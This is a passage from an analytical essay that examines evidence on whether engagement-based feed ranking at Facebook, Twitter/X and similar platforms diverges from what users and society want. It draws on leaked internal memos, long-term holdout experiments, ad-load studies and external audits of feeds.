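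Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing the idea, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Zuckerberg had heard about the harm and still preferred the metric to a correction, so this looks at least partly like the conflict of interest described earlier rather than pure misspecification.

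Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated post from after the civic and health change, is typical of the leaked material. Staff planned to remove the downstream share prediction for all content in countries at risk of violence, and to compare this with slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares and with demoting posts at least two reshares deep. The test would last a month, with 3% of users split across the three conditions and 1% as a control group. The staff credited every measure with "proven effects" on misinformation, but the evidence was behind internal links. A colleague commented that one of the linked analyses covered only the US, and asked whether there were data for the at-risk countries.

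### What staff found in the feed

"Does Facebook reward outrage?", a memo from November 2018, found that BuzzFeed links whose posts had more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't show that anger caused the clicks, because an important story may attract both. But a formula that gives 30 points for a comment treats the two cases the same, and the memo's author warned that some publishers would seek profit this way, to their audience's detriment.

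Cunningham and colleagues cite two further internal analyses. In 2019, posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be rated low quality by Facebook's own scoring system. In 2020, researchers used a survey that asked people whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, were rated "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often.

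The survey measured users' opinions about society's target, and the result is good evidence for the gap claim. It is also suggestive evidence for the selection claim, because ranking helps determine reach. It isn't a proper test of that claim, because the researchers had no comparison feed and a post can also reach millions because a famous page published it. The survey question also wasn't neutral. Former employees have said that Facebook chose it because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

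In a public note of November 2018, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Changing the rules did not help, because the same pattern appeared near the new line. The pattern held for news, revealing photographs and posts just short of hate speech. His solution was to reduce distribution increasingly steeply as content approached the line, so that creators would gain nothing by getting close to it.

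Zuckerberg's statement is about the best evidence a company's word can provide of a gap between engagement and stated preference. He had no obvious reason to invent a flaw in his own product, and he was describing research in which the two pointed in opposite directions. But he gave no figures for either, so we can't tell from his statement how large the gap is.

### The 2018 holdout

When the documents came out, Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades. He was surely right, but the data scientists had made the narrower complaint that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

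Facebook had kept a group of users on the older ranking. In a 2018 comparison with that group, the meaningful social interactions (MSI) ranking increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, a tiny gain that would raise a 20% share of users to about 20.1%. A survey of 100,000 people, which compared recent MSI changes with a six-month holdout, found no difference in general well-being. Effects on satisfaction with the feed and its perceived relevance were insignificant or barely significant.

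A null result from 100,000 people is stronger evidence than one from a few hundred. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations. Compared with the old ranking, MSI therefore probably didn't make the average user noticeably more miserable or noticeably happier within six months, although Zuckerberg had said the change was for users' well-being.

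This seems to conflict with another finding from 2018. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. One possible explanation is that publishers had started posting worse material, which people in the holdout would have seen too. Another is that users had grown tired of Facebook after a bad year for the company. The holdout can't separate these explanations, so it is important to know what publishers were doing.

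### Whether publishers and parties adapted

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official in the autumn of 2018 to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

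Political parties in Europe reported a similar effect. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

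People rarely volunteer that they have made their own work nastier, so these accounts are somewhat credible. But the witnesses also had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that wants to attack its rivals anyway can use the algorithm as an excuse. Poland also held local elections in October 2018, and campaigns tend to be negative. The 80% figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour rather than a count of its posts.

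Hagey and Horwitz also cite the digital risk firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. That period begins before MSI, in the middle of a constitutional crisis, so the rise is poor evidence of ranking's effects.

Another producer response is better documented. An internal analysis in 2019, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, found that people outside the US, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular Facebook pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost copied content that had already attracted high engagement. This is a clear case of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, because the administrators scored well on engagement without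 making anything. This evidence does not show that MSI caused the problem, since any engagement ranking would reward the same tactic.

Measurements from outside the company mostly concern what spread on Facebook rather than what publishers produced. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports that the tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics doing well about 14 months after the launch. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US party pages in which Republican posts gained ground from late 2018, although Democratic parties posted more often. The shift came most of a year after MSI began, and the researchers said they couldn't identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Both findings are consistent with ranking having changed whose posts spread while publishers kept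 posting much as before.

Based on the leaked documents, some publishers and parties probably did change what they posted in response to Facebook's ranking in 2018 and 2019. The evidence for how many changed, and by how much, comes almost entirely from what they said themselves. A convincing test would compare what a party posted on Facebook with what it published elsewhere at the same time, before and after January 2018.

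### The angry reaction

Facebook made a related mistake in 2017, before MSI, when it began counting each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. According to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so indicates a stronger response. The company also habitually gave high weights to new features it wanted people to use.

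Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces an early message in which an employee asked whether the weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to express dislike, when the click would lead Facebook to show more posts of that kind. In such a case, even if Facebook predicted the click perfectly, its formula would raise the post's ranking when it should lower it.

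The correction took three years:

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | All emoji reactions had the same value |
| 2018 | 4 | All emoji reactions still had the same value |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists found angry reactions "much more frequent" on toxic posts and misinformation; managers rejected proposals for a lower value |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Research showed that users disliked receiving angry reactions |
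| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" went to 2 |

After the last change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had never been a trade-off.

Wolfe (2021), in the magazine *Reason*, objects that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it about 25 times as often. Counts in a 2020 document support that ratio, with 429 million angry reactions a week, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied about 2 billion points a week and love reactions 55 billion. It is true that Facebook gave angry reactions five points, but saying so is misleading if it suggests that anger drove the whole feed. The weight could still matter a great deal for a political post that drew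 mostly angry reactions.

The absence of a trade-off is less surprising given how few points the angry reaction contributed. Removing them was unlikely to reduce activity much, and the result is weak evidence of what would happen if Facebook stopped counting comments. The improvement may not all be due to the angry reaction, because Facebook made several other changes around the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. The choice of zero also wasn't purely scientific. According to a July 2020 proposal quoted by Metz, the communications department had been asked whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

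Other weights were far more extreme. Live video could count for up to 600 times its normal value until Facebook imposed a cap of 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. In 2019 a data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion. The usual penalty for a bad post was to halve its score, which still left a post with a billion points at the top of the feed. The very heavy-tailed scores that matter so much in the theoretical models were thus a practical problem at Facebook, though it isn't clear how much of the tail was error and how much was real popularity.

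### Political posts without comments and shares

Facebook eventually stopped boosting political posts for their predicted comments and shares. In February 2021, a month after the Capitol riot, it began testing ways to show less political content. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced that August that some tests would put "less emphasis" on the chance that someone would comment on or share a political post, and more on the chance of negative feedback. Employees wrote more bluntly in an internal document, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that "we take away all weight by which we uprank a post" based on those predictions.

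Users in the tests reported seeing less content that they did not find valuable, and Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. This time usage fell, and the company accepted the loss, according to Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*, which discusses a January 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article. This is evidence against the idea that Facebook would never give up engagement, and against generalizing from the case of the angry reaction.

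In late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board went further and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, whatever their quality. Viewership fell more for publishers that Facebook itself rated as high quality than for outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose. An internal presentation warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but disliked the divisiveness and the falsehoods. The share of US users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at around 60%.

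Comparing the two changes helps assess the repair claim. Removing the comment and share predictions took out signals that rewarded conflict. Demoting all political content replaced them with a cruder proxy, because whether a post is political is a poor measure of whether it is unpleasant, and the ranking failed to match what users wanted in a new way.

Facebook backed away from the broad demotion. According to the *Journal*'s reporting, as quoted by Social Media Today, political content had fallen from 6% of views around the 2020 election to less than 3%, and Facebook was shifting its ranking of sensitive topics towards what users said they valued. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports a wider decline in the visibility of news over the same years. Meta changed its approach to political content again in January 2025.

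## Long-running experiments inside the platforms

Facebook's leaked notes rarely report effects beyond a few months. A handful of experiments have run long enough to test a proxy against a company's actual goal of long-run revenue. Most targets can't be checked this way, but revenue depends on people continuing to use the product, and a company can count how many still do a year later.

Companies seldom wait for long-term results before making a decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and the company extrapolates from the results, using short-term use as a proxy for long-term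 use.

### How a two-week test can favour the wrong version

A ranking change can affect how much people do on each visit and how often they come back. The effect on a visit is immediate, but the effect on return visits takes longer because people have to notice that the feed has got worse and then break a habit. The participants in the 2026 workshop estimated that on social media a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users.

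Suppose a platform drops its rule against clickbait. People open more posts per visit, so total use immediately rises by 1%. Some of them also begin to drift away, which will eventually cost 3% of use. Half of that loss arrives in the first 30 days, half of the remainder in the next 30, and so on. (These numbers are invented, apart from the one-month half-life.) After t days, the percentage change in total use is

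1 − 3 × (1 − 2^(−t/30)).

| Days since the change | Change in total use |
|---|---|
| 7 | +0.55% |
| 14 | +0.17% |
| 30 | −0.50% |
| 90 | −1.63% |
| 365 | −2.00% |

A two-week test would show an average gain of 0.56%, and the platform would launch the change, but use would fall below its starting level on day 18. The analysts would have made no statistical mistake. Testing ten times as many users for the same two weeks would produce the same misleading result with a smaller margin of error.

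A short test also includes too few occasional users, because a platform can only enrol people who visit while the test is running. These users may be the slowest to react. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) reports that when LinkedIn varied the number of ads in its feed, daily visitors settled into new habits quickly, while less active members were still adjusting months later.

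### Clickbait, tabloid videos and quality rules

Facebook ran an experiment much like the invented one. Employees called it the "minimum integrity holdout", and it gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest impact. After one month, according to an internal document from 2019, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, the group was less active than users with the full set of quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and don't say how large the difference was.

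The obvious explanation is that clickbait slowly drove people away, but Facebook also kept changing its ranking during those two years. If it added better quality rules that the holdout group never received, those rules may have made the difference, and the one-month result may have been right about the original ones. Sigerson and colleagues list this as a general problem with long holdouts, which often compare an old product with one that keeps changing.

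YouTube had to correct its proxy more than once. In 2012 it switched from ranking videos by clicks to using a combination of clicks and watch time. People can be drawn to click by a misleading thumbnail, but they rarely keep watching for ten minutes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 account by Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. They report no figures or comparison group, and YouTube was growing quickly anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the new objective.

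Watch time then turned out to favour some videos YouTube did not want to promote. In an undated test Goodrow described in a 2017 book, YouTube demoted videos it considered "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months the loss had disappeared and they were watching more than a holdout group. This is an executive's account of a success, and outsiders can't check it. But if the numbers are right, a team that judged the change by watch time after the usual two weeks would probably have abandoned it.

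In an experiment from 2013 or earlier, which Sigerson and colleagues summarize, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. If engagement had been measured by the number of queries, it would have appeared to improve at first.

### Feeds with the ranking turned off

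It doesn't follow that platforms would keep more users without engagement predictions. The evidence on that question points the other way.

In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report from the leaked documents that these users' time on Facebook had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) relays the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's account of a February 2018 test, possibly the same one, in which a Facebook researcher switched off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million people. Engagement dropped significantly. People hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow.

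People without ranking also made Facebook more money, because they scrolled longer to find something interesting and saw more advertisements along the way. If both accounts describe the same test, time in the feed must have risen while total time on Facebook fell. Techdirt presents the result as evidence against the idea that Facebook cares only about revenue, since the company kept ranking. Ten days of advertising revenue alone would have given Facebook a reason to abolish ranking, but a company that cared only about revenue over several years would have kept it too.

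Twitter ran a much longer test. From June 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts without algorithmic ranking and compared them with a random 4% that had it, according to Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. Accounts stayed in their groups permanently, and Twitter added new accounts at random as people created them. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that people with ranked timelines saw more posts overall. Cunningham and colleagues, citing a 2022 version of that study, reported that the chronological group had about 38% fewer impressions a day.

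An impression is one post on one screen, so this figure doesn't show that people visited less often. But several other platforms told the workshop behind the Cunningham paper that users in their long-term chronological groups had substantially lower retention and spent less time, and that these differences lasted for months or years. Time spent also fell in Meta's experiments around the 2020 US election, discussed later.

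Twitter's longer test helps answer an objection to Facebook's. "Is Ranking Good?", the internal presentation that Cameron and colleagues published, argued that ranking had removed almost all the downside of adding a friend, because users with no shared interests rarely see each other's posts. Someone who has accepted hundreds of such friends will get a dreadful feed when ranking is removed. Ten days is not long enough to prune the list, so a short test may exaggerate how much people need ranking. Twitter's chronological users had years to choose whom to follow with an unranked timeline in mind, and they still saw far fewer posts.

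The ranked feeds in all these tests were full production systems that used quality terms as well as engagement predictions, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some filters for quality and variety. The tests therefore support ranking as platforms practise it. They don't show how a feed ranked purely by engagement would compare with a chronological one after two years, and the minimum integrity holdout is a reason to think the engagement-only feed's advantage would be smaller.

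### Fewer notifications

A notification can bring someone back today but make them more likely to ignore the next one. For more than a year, Facebook ran an experiment in which it sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant. Sigerson and colleagues, summarizing a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team, report that time spent fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. In the post's title, Meta's team also credits the policy with greater user satisfaction. The summary by Sigerson and colleagues doesn't give the size of the early loss or the later gain.

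Meta (2022) describes a related approach on Instagram. Its engineers used causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what would have happened without an intervention, to identify very active users who would probably see the content without a notification. Instagram could then send fewer notifications while, Meta said, "improving overall user experience". Counting clicks on notifications credits the notifications with visits that these users would have made anyway.

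Notifications also show how a good predictor of long-term use can stop working. One participant in the 2026 workshop described a platform that finds, from past experiments, that changes which raise activity on day 7 also tend to raise it on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without producing whatever had made it a sign of lasting interest. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, with a product team rather than an algorithm as the optimizer.

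### How many ads people will tolerate

Advertising experiments are the best publicly documented in this area. Their proxy is short-term revenue rather than engagement, but the timing problem is the same, because an extra ad brings in money immediately while users may take a year to react.

What users have learned is hard to separate from the direct effect of seeing more ads today. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google separated the two for its search engine. One group of users sees extra ads for several months while another sees the normal number. Google then shows both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from their earlier experience.

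That method produces no result until the treatment has ended, so Google added a second group, drawn anew each day from users who normally get the standard version. Both groups see the same extra ads that day, but only the long-term group has been seeing them for months. The difference in their behavior measures what users have learned while the treatment is still running. Across ten changes to ads and their ranking, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

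Hohnhold et al. (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, found that seeing or clicking on poor ads made people less willing to click on any ads, which Google calls ads blindness, while good ads made them more willing. They attribute both effects to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and they report that this benefited both users and the business.

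Pandora, an internet radio service, ran the largest of these experiments from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes almost 35 million listeners, divided into nine groups with different amounts of advertising and a control group with the usual amount. The groups ranged from about 2.7 ads an hour to about 5.0. By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%.

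Listeners responded slowly. At the start of the experiment, a 1% increase in advertising reduced listening hours by about 0.02%. By the end the reduction was 0.07%, and it had levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A one-month test would have found about a third of the true effect. Goli and colleagues attributed about 18% of the loss to people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, 42% to active listeners using it on fewer days, and 40% to people who did not listen at all in the final month. A metric based on session length would therefore have missed most of the loss.

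Even so, listening in Pandora's experiment fell from the beginning, and the loss grew over time without reversing. One extra ad per hour increased the ad load by about 28%, so with 2.1% fewer hours Pandora would still have played roughly 25% more ads. Some listeners also responded by paying for the ad-free version.

Learning appeared to matter less at LinkedIn. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads from three posts to nine, with about a million members in each long-term group. After three months, the additional effect of learning on ad clicks and revenue was much smaller than the immediate effect of the change. They suggest that ads in a visual feed are probably less intrusive than ads that interrupt music. But most of the long-term effects were still growing when they wrote, and the effects in Pandora's experiment took 12 to 15 months to level off.

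Past data are not a safe substitute for a long experiment. When Goli and colleagues ignored the random assignment and applied standard statistical methods to Pandora's records, they often got biased estimates. Some got the direction of the effect wrong, such as a finding that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions.

### How often the early result is wrong

Despite these cases, most participants in the 2026 workshop thought that effects rarely change sign as a test runs longer, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft's researchers wrote in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction.

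More often, an effect changes in size over time. Pinterest's experiment with badges raised daily active users by 7% soon after it began, but by only 2.5% later. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, the number of people watching at least one video a day rose, and the effect grew over more than four months.

The reassuring numbers cover only two months, which is short compared with the two years of Facebook's holdout. With a half-life of one month, a quarter of the effect on daily users would still be to come after two months. Companies also tend to stop experiments whose early results look bad, so a change that starts badly and ends well will rarely run long enough to be counted. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce.

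On a platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year, a 5% error rate would still affect 500 decisions, although many of these would be close calls with little at stake. More importantly, the workshop thought reversals were more common with changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. A two-week test may therefore be adequate for a new button but a poor way to decide how much clickbait to show.

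### Long-run use and users' interests

Long holdouts are well suited to testing the gap claim when the target is long-run use of the company's product and the items being ranked are versions of that product. Most versions rank similarly on short-term activity and long-run use, but some don't, particularly those that change quality. The experiments are also good evidence for the repair claim when long-run use is the target. Adding quality terms, or filtering notifications by relevance, seems to have raised long-run use even where it lowered short-term activity at first.

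These experiments fit the reversal claim only loosely. People use a platform more with full ranking than with a chronological feed, but removing some of the quality terms from the ranking formula lowers use after two years. This resembles a rise followed by a fall as engagement gains influence, but the results come from different experiments, and nobody has published a test that raised the weight on engagement in steps and then waited a year.

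Experiments that split viewers reveal little about how producers respond, so Facebook's holdout may understate the effect of its rules against clickbait. Google's design, however, can detect lasting changes in users. One such change is ads blindness, in which users learn to ignore ads. This makes clicks harder to get, the opposite of what the user-change claim predicts.

The evidence about users' own interests is much thinner. When people leave a worse feed, their leaving is probably evidence of its value to them, but people who stay may do so out of habit or because their friends are there. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention can look healthy almost until users quit. Facebook did ask people about their well-being in its 2018 holdout for meaningful social interactions, and found no difference.

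Twitter's holdout shows the limits of judging a feed by how much people use it. The share of impressions that went to posts Twitter's researchers classed as "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher in the chronological group. But that group saw 38% fewer posts overall, so its members saw about a third fewer such posts. Ranking slightly reduced the proportion of these posts in people's feeds but increased the number they saw, and an impressions metric would count all the extra reading as a gain.

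## Outside audits of what engagement ranking selects

In their own experiments, platforms can measure how much people use a feed, but they rarely publish what the feed contained or whether users wanted to see it. Outside researchers instead collect feeds from volunteers' browsers, or create accounts and record what a platform shows them. These audits are the most direct public evidence on the gap and selection claims. Their results differ on some points, partly because each audit compares the ranked feed with a different baseline.

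### Two timelines for the same Twitter user

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two timelines for each of 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked timeline and covered the page meanwhile so that nobody read the tweets early. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 usable surveys, according to the longer preprint by Milli and colleagues. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines.

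For each tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side (out-group animosity), and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Another question measured stated preference by asking whether they wanted to see tweets like this one on Twitter ("no", "indifferent" or "yes").

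| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Feeling towards the political out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Feeling towards the political in-group | +0.08 SD |
| Stated preference, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
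| Stated preference, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

All of these differences are statistically significant, and Milli and colleagues preregistered their analysis. They expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the ranked timeline, reasoning that a platform that tests for retention would learn to please people. Readers felt happier but also angrier.

The effects on content are far larger than the 0.05 SD that ranking changes typically produce in well-being or polarization, but they are differences between sets of tweets, not lasting differences between people. Some are also modest in absolute terms. The share of tweets with out-group animosity, for example, rose from 8.5% to 11.6%. Some of this rise could come from a larger number of political tweets, because the researchers counted every non-political tweet as free of animosity. More political tweets can't fully explain the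 rise in anger, because anger also rose among political tweets alone.

### Why the split in stated preference matters

In Twitter's long-running test, people saw far more posts with ranking than without it. Yet users in Milli and colleagues' audit wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones. On a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the overall gain was 0.023, equivalent to moving one tweet in 43 from "indifferent" to "yes". This supports the claim that there is a gap between what engagement ranking selects and what users say they want, since a ranking that closely tracked stated preference should have beaten a list of recent posts by more.

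The evidence gives more limited support to the selection claim. The overall rating rose under engagement ranking, but it should have fallen if the ranking generally filled feeds with posts that users would rather not see. The rating fell only for political tweets, by 0.065 points, equivalent to one in 15 moving from "yes" to "indifferent". Ranking must therefore have improved the rest of the timeline. If, for illustration, a third of the tweets in each timeline were political, the others would have had to gain about 0.067 points to produce the overall rise.

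So the evidence for selection concerns only political tweets. It indicates that Twitter's ranking made a worse choice of these tweets, but the ones it selected still had an average rating of 0.465, well above "indifferent".

The sample was younger and more Democratic than US Twitter users in general. The "engagement-based" timeline also reflected more than engagement. In February 2023, three days into the study, the journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had created a system for showing people his tweets first.

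*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a second audit from that winter, suggests that Twitter's ranking did not simply favour the most popular tweets. The audit sorted tweets by how often people who saw them responded. Ranking cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88%. It raised visibility by about 75% across most of the range of retweet rates, but by only 34% near the top. The ranking formula used the engagement predicted from each user, which is different from a tweet's overall popularity, and it had other terms too.

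### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues simulated a third timeline from the ten tweets that each participant rated highest, breaking ties at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

Most of the political improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Compared with Twitter's timeline, the new one had fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side but about as many attacking the other side. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two timelines in how readers felt about either side.

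Stated preference is therefore an imperfect measure of at least one target, the interests of society. Users may sincerely want to hear less from their opponents, in which case the simulated timeline served them well, but a society that wants citizens to understand each other might prefer a different timeline. A platform that switched from clicks to survey answers would have a better proxy for what users want, but perhaps not for what society wants.

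The simulation was also a weak test of what such a ranking could do. Because the timelines overlapped, it had only about 18 tweets per participant to choose from, so it selected more than half of them, and Twitter's ranking had picked many of those in the first place. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that favoured tweets without animosity when choosing between tweets that the reader had rated equally. It greatly reduced hostile content without lowering stated preference or increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. Nobody used either version as a working feed, whereas the tests of other objectives discussed later were live.

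### Friends' posts on Facebook

An audit of Facebook that defined groups by race and religion instead of politics found the opposite pattern. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people are more prejudiced when they act quickly than when they deliberate. An algorithm that learns from quick behaviour should therefore favour users' own group more than the users would on reflection.

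The researchers interviewed 662 Facebook users in the US by video call. While each user shared their screen, an interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in the News Feed, and the user rated the posts by people on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to"). Interviewers also noted the apparent race of each poster, without telling users that the study was about race. Among posts that users rated equally, those by someone of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. Among 200 users in India, posts by someone of the same religion appeared 1.11 places higher.

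The difference of about one place out of 60 was comparable to the effect of a large difference in stated preference. In the US, own-group posts in the bottom quarter of users' ratings ranked above other posts in the next quarter up. This implies that a substantially better rating moved a post up the feed very little, which is perhaps stronger evidence for the gap claim than the group difference. But Facebook had already selected the 60 posts from a much larger pool, and ratings and rank may have been more closely related across the whole pool.

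Agan and colleagues could compare three sets of ten posts for each of 104 of the US users. People of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the posts that users rated highest, 50.5% of those at the top of the feed, and 59.9% of those that users had most recently reacted to or commented on. The feed's own-race share was therefore between users' stated preferences and their behavior, as one would expect from a ranking that mixes engagement with other signals.

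Agan and colleagues tested whether haste explains the difference by examining a second Facebook algorithm, which suggests new friends. Users say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, and the researchers detected no favouritism in the suggestions. This fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

Their laboratory evidence is cleaner, though mixed. They asked 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers whose names suggested a race and gender. Participants under time pressure were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for those with plenty of time. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no statistically significant favouritism in either condition. Yet in both experiments, an algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured the participant's own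 group more than one trained on unhurried choices. Ranking can magnify small differences because it turns them into a strict order. A post with a 5.1% predicted chance of a click always ranks above one with a 5.0% chance.

Across the Facebook and Twitter audits, engagement ranking showed people more content from their own race or religion than they asked for, while ranking by stated preference showed them more from their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be a deliberate preference rather than a reflex. If so, whether engagement ranking shows people more or less of their own group than they want depends on the kind of group, and neither audit supports a general rule that engagement ranking creates echo chambers.

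### Values and replies on X

A more recent audit used people's values as the target. In September and October 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied the 715 US X users mentioned earlier (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, 2026). Participants stated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then examined which posts X promoted from followed accounts to the "For You" feed.

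People tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between a person's own values and those in posts from followed accounts was 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between a person's values and those that X's ranking promoted was −0.15. The ranking made posts about conformity and security more visible and posts about caring and dependability less visible. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive when the study was repeated.

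Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the mismatch with participants' values. The posts that participants liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, which makes sense if people often reply to argue. Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the weights alone could produce the mismatch.

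This explanation agrees with what Nikita Bier wrote about replies and ragebait, but the direct evidence for it is limited. The researchers had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so they probably had only about 65 replies to analyse. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

Values are also an indirect measure of what someone wants from a feed. A person who values security may not want to read many posts about threats. Milli and colleagues measured what users want more directly by asking about individual tweets, and they found a small overall gain rather than a negative correlation.

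### Accounts without people

Recruiting volunteers is expensive, and those who agree to install tracking software may be unusual. Many researchers therefore use automated accounts, also called sock puppets. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes the common objection that recommendations reflect what an algorithm has learned from users in general. Unless the researcher controls for behaviour, a skewed feed may show only what similar users like.

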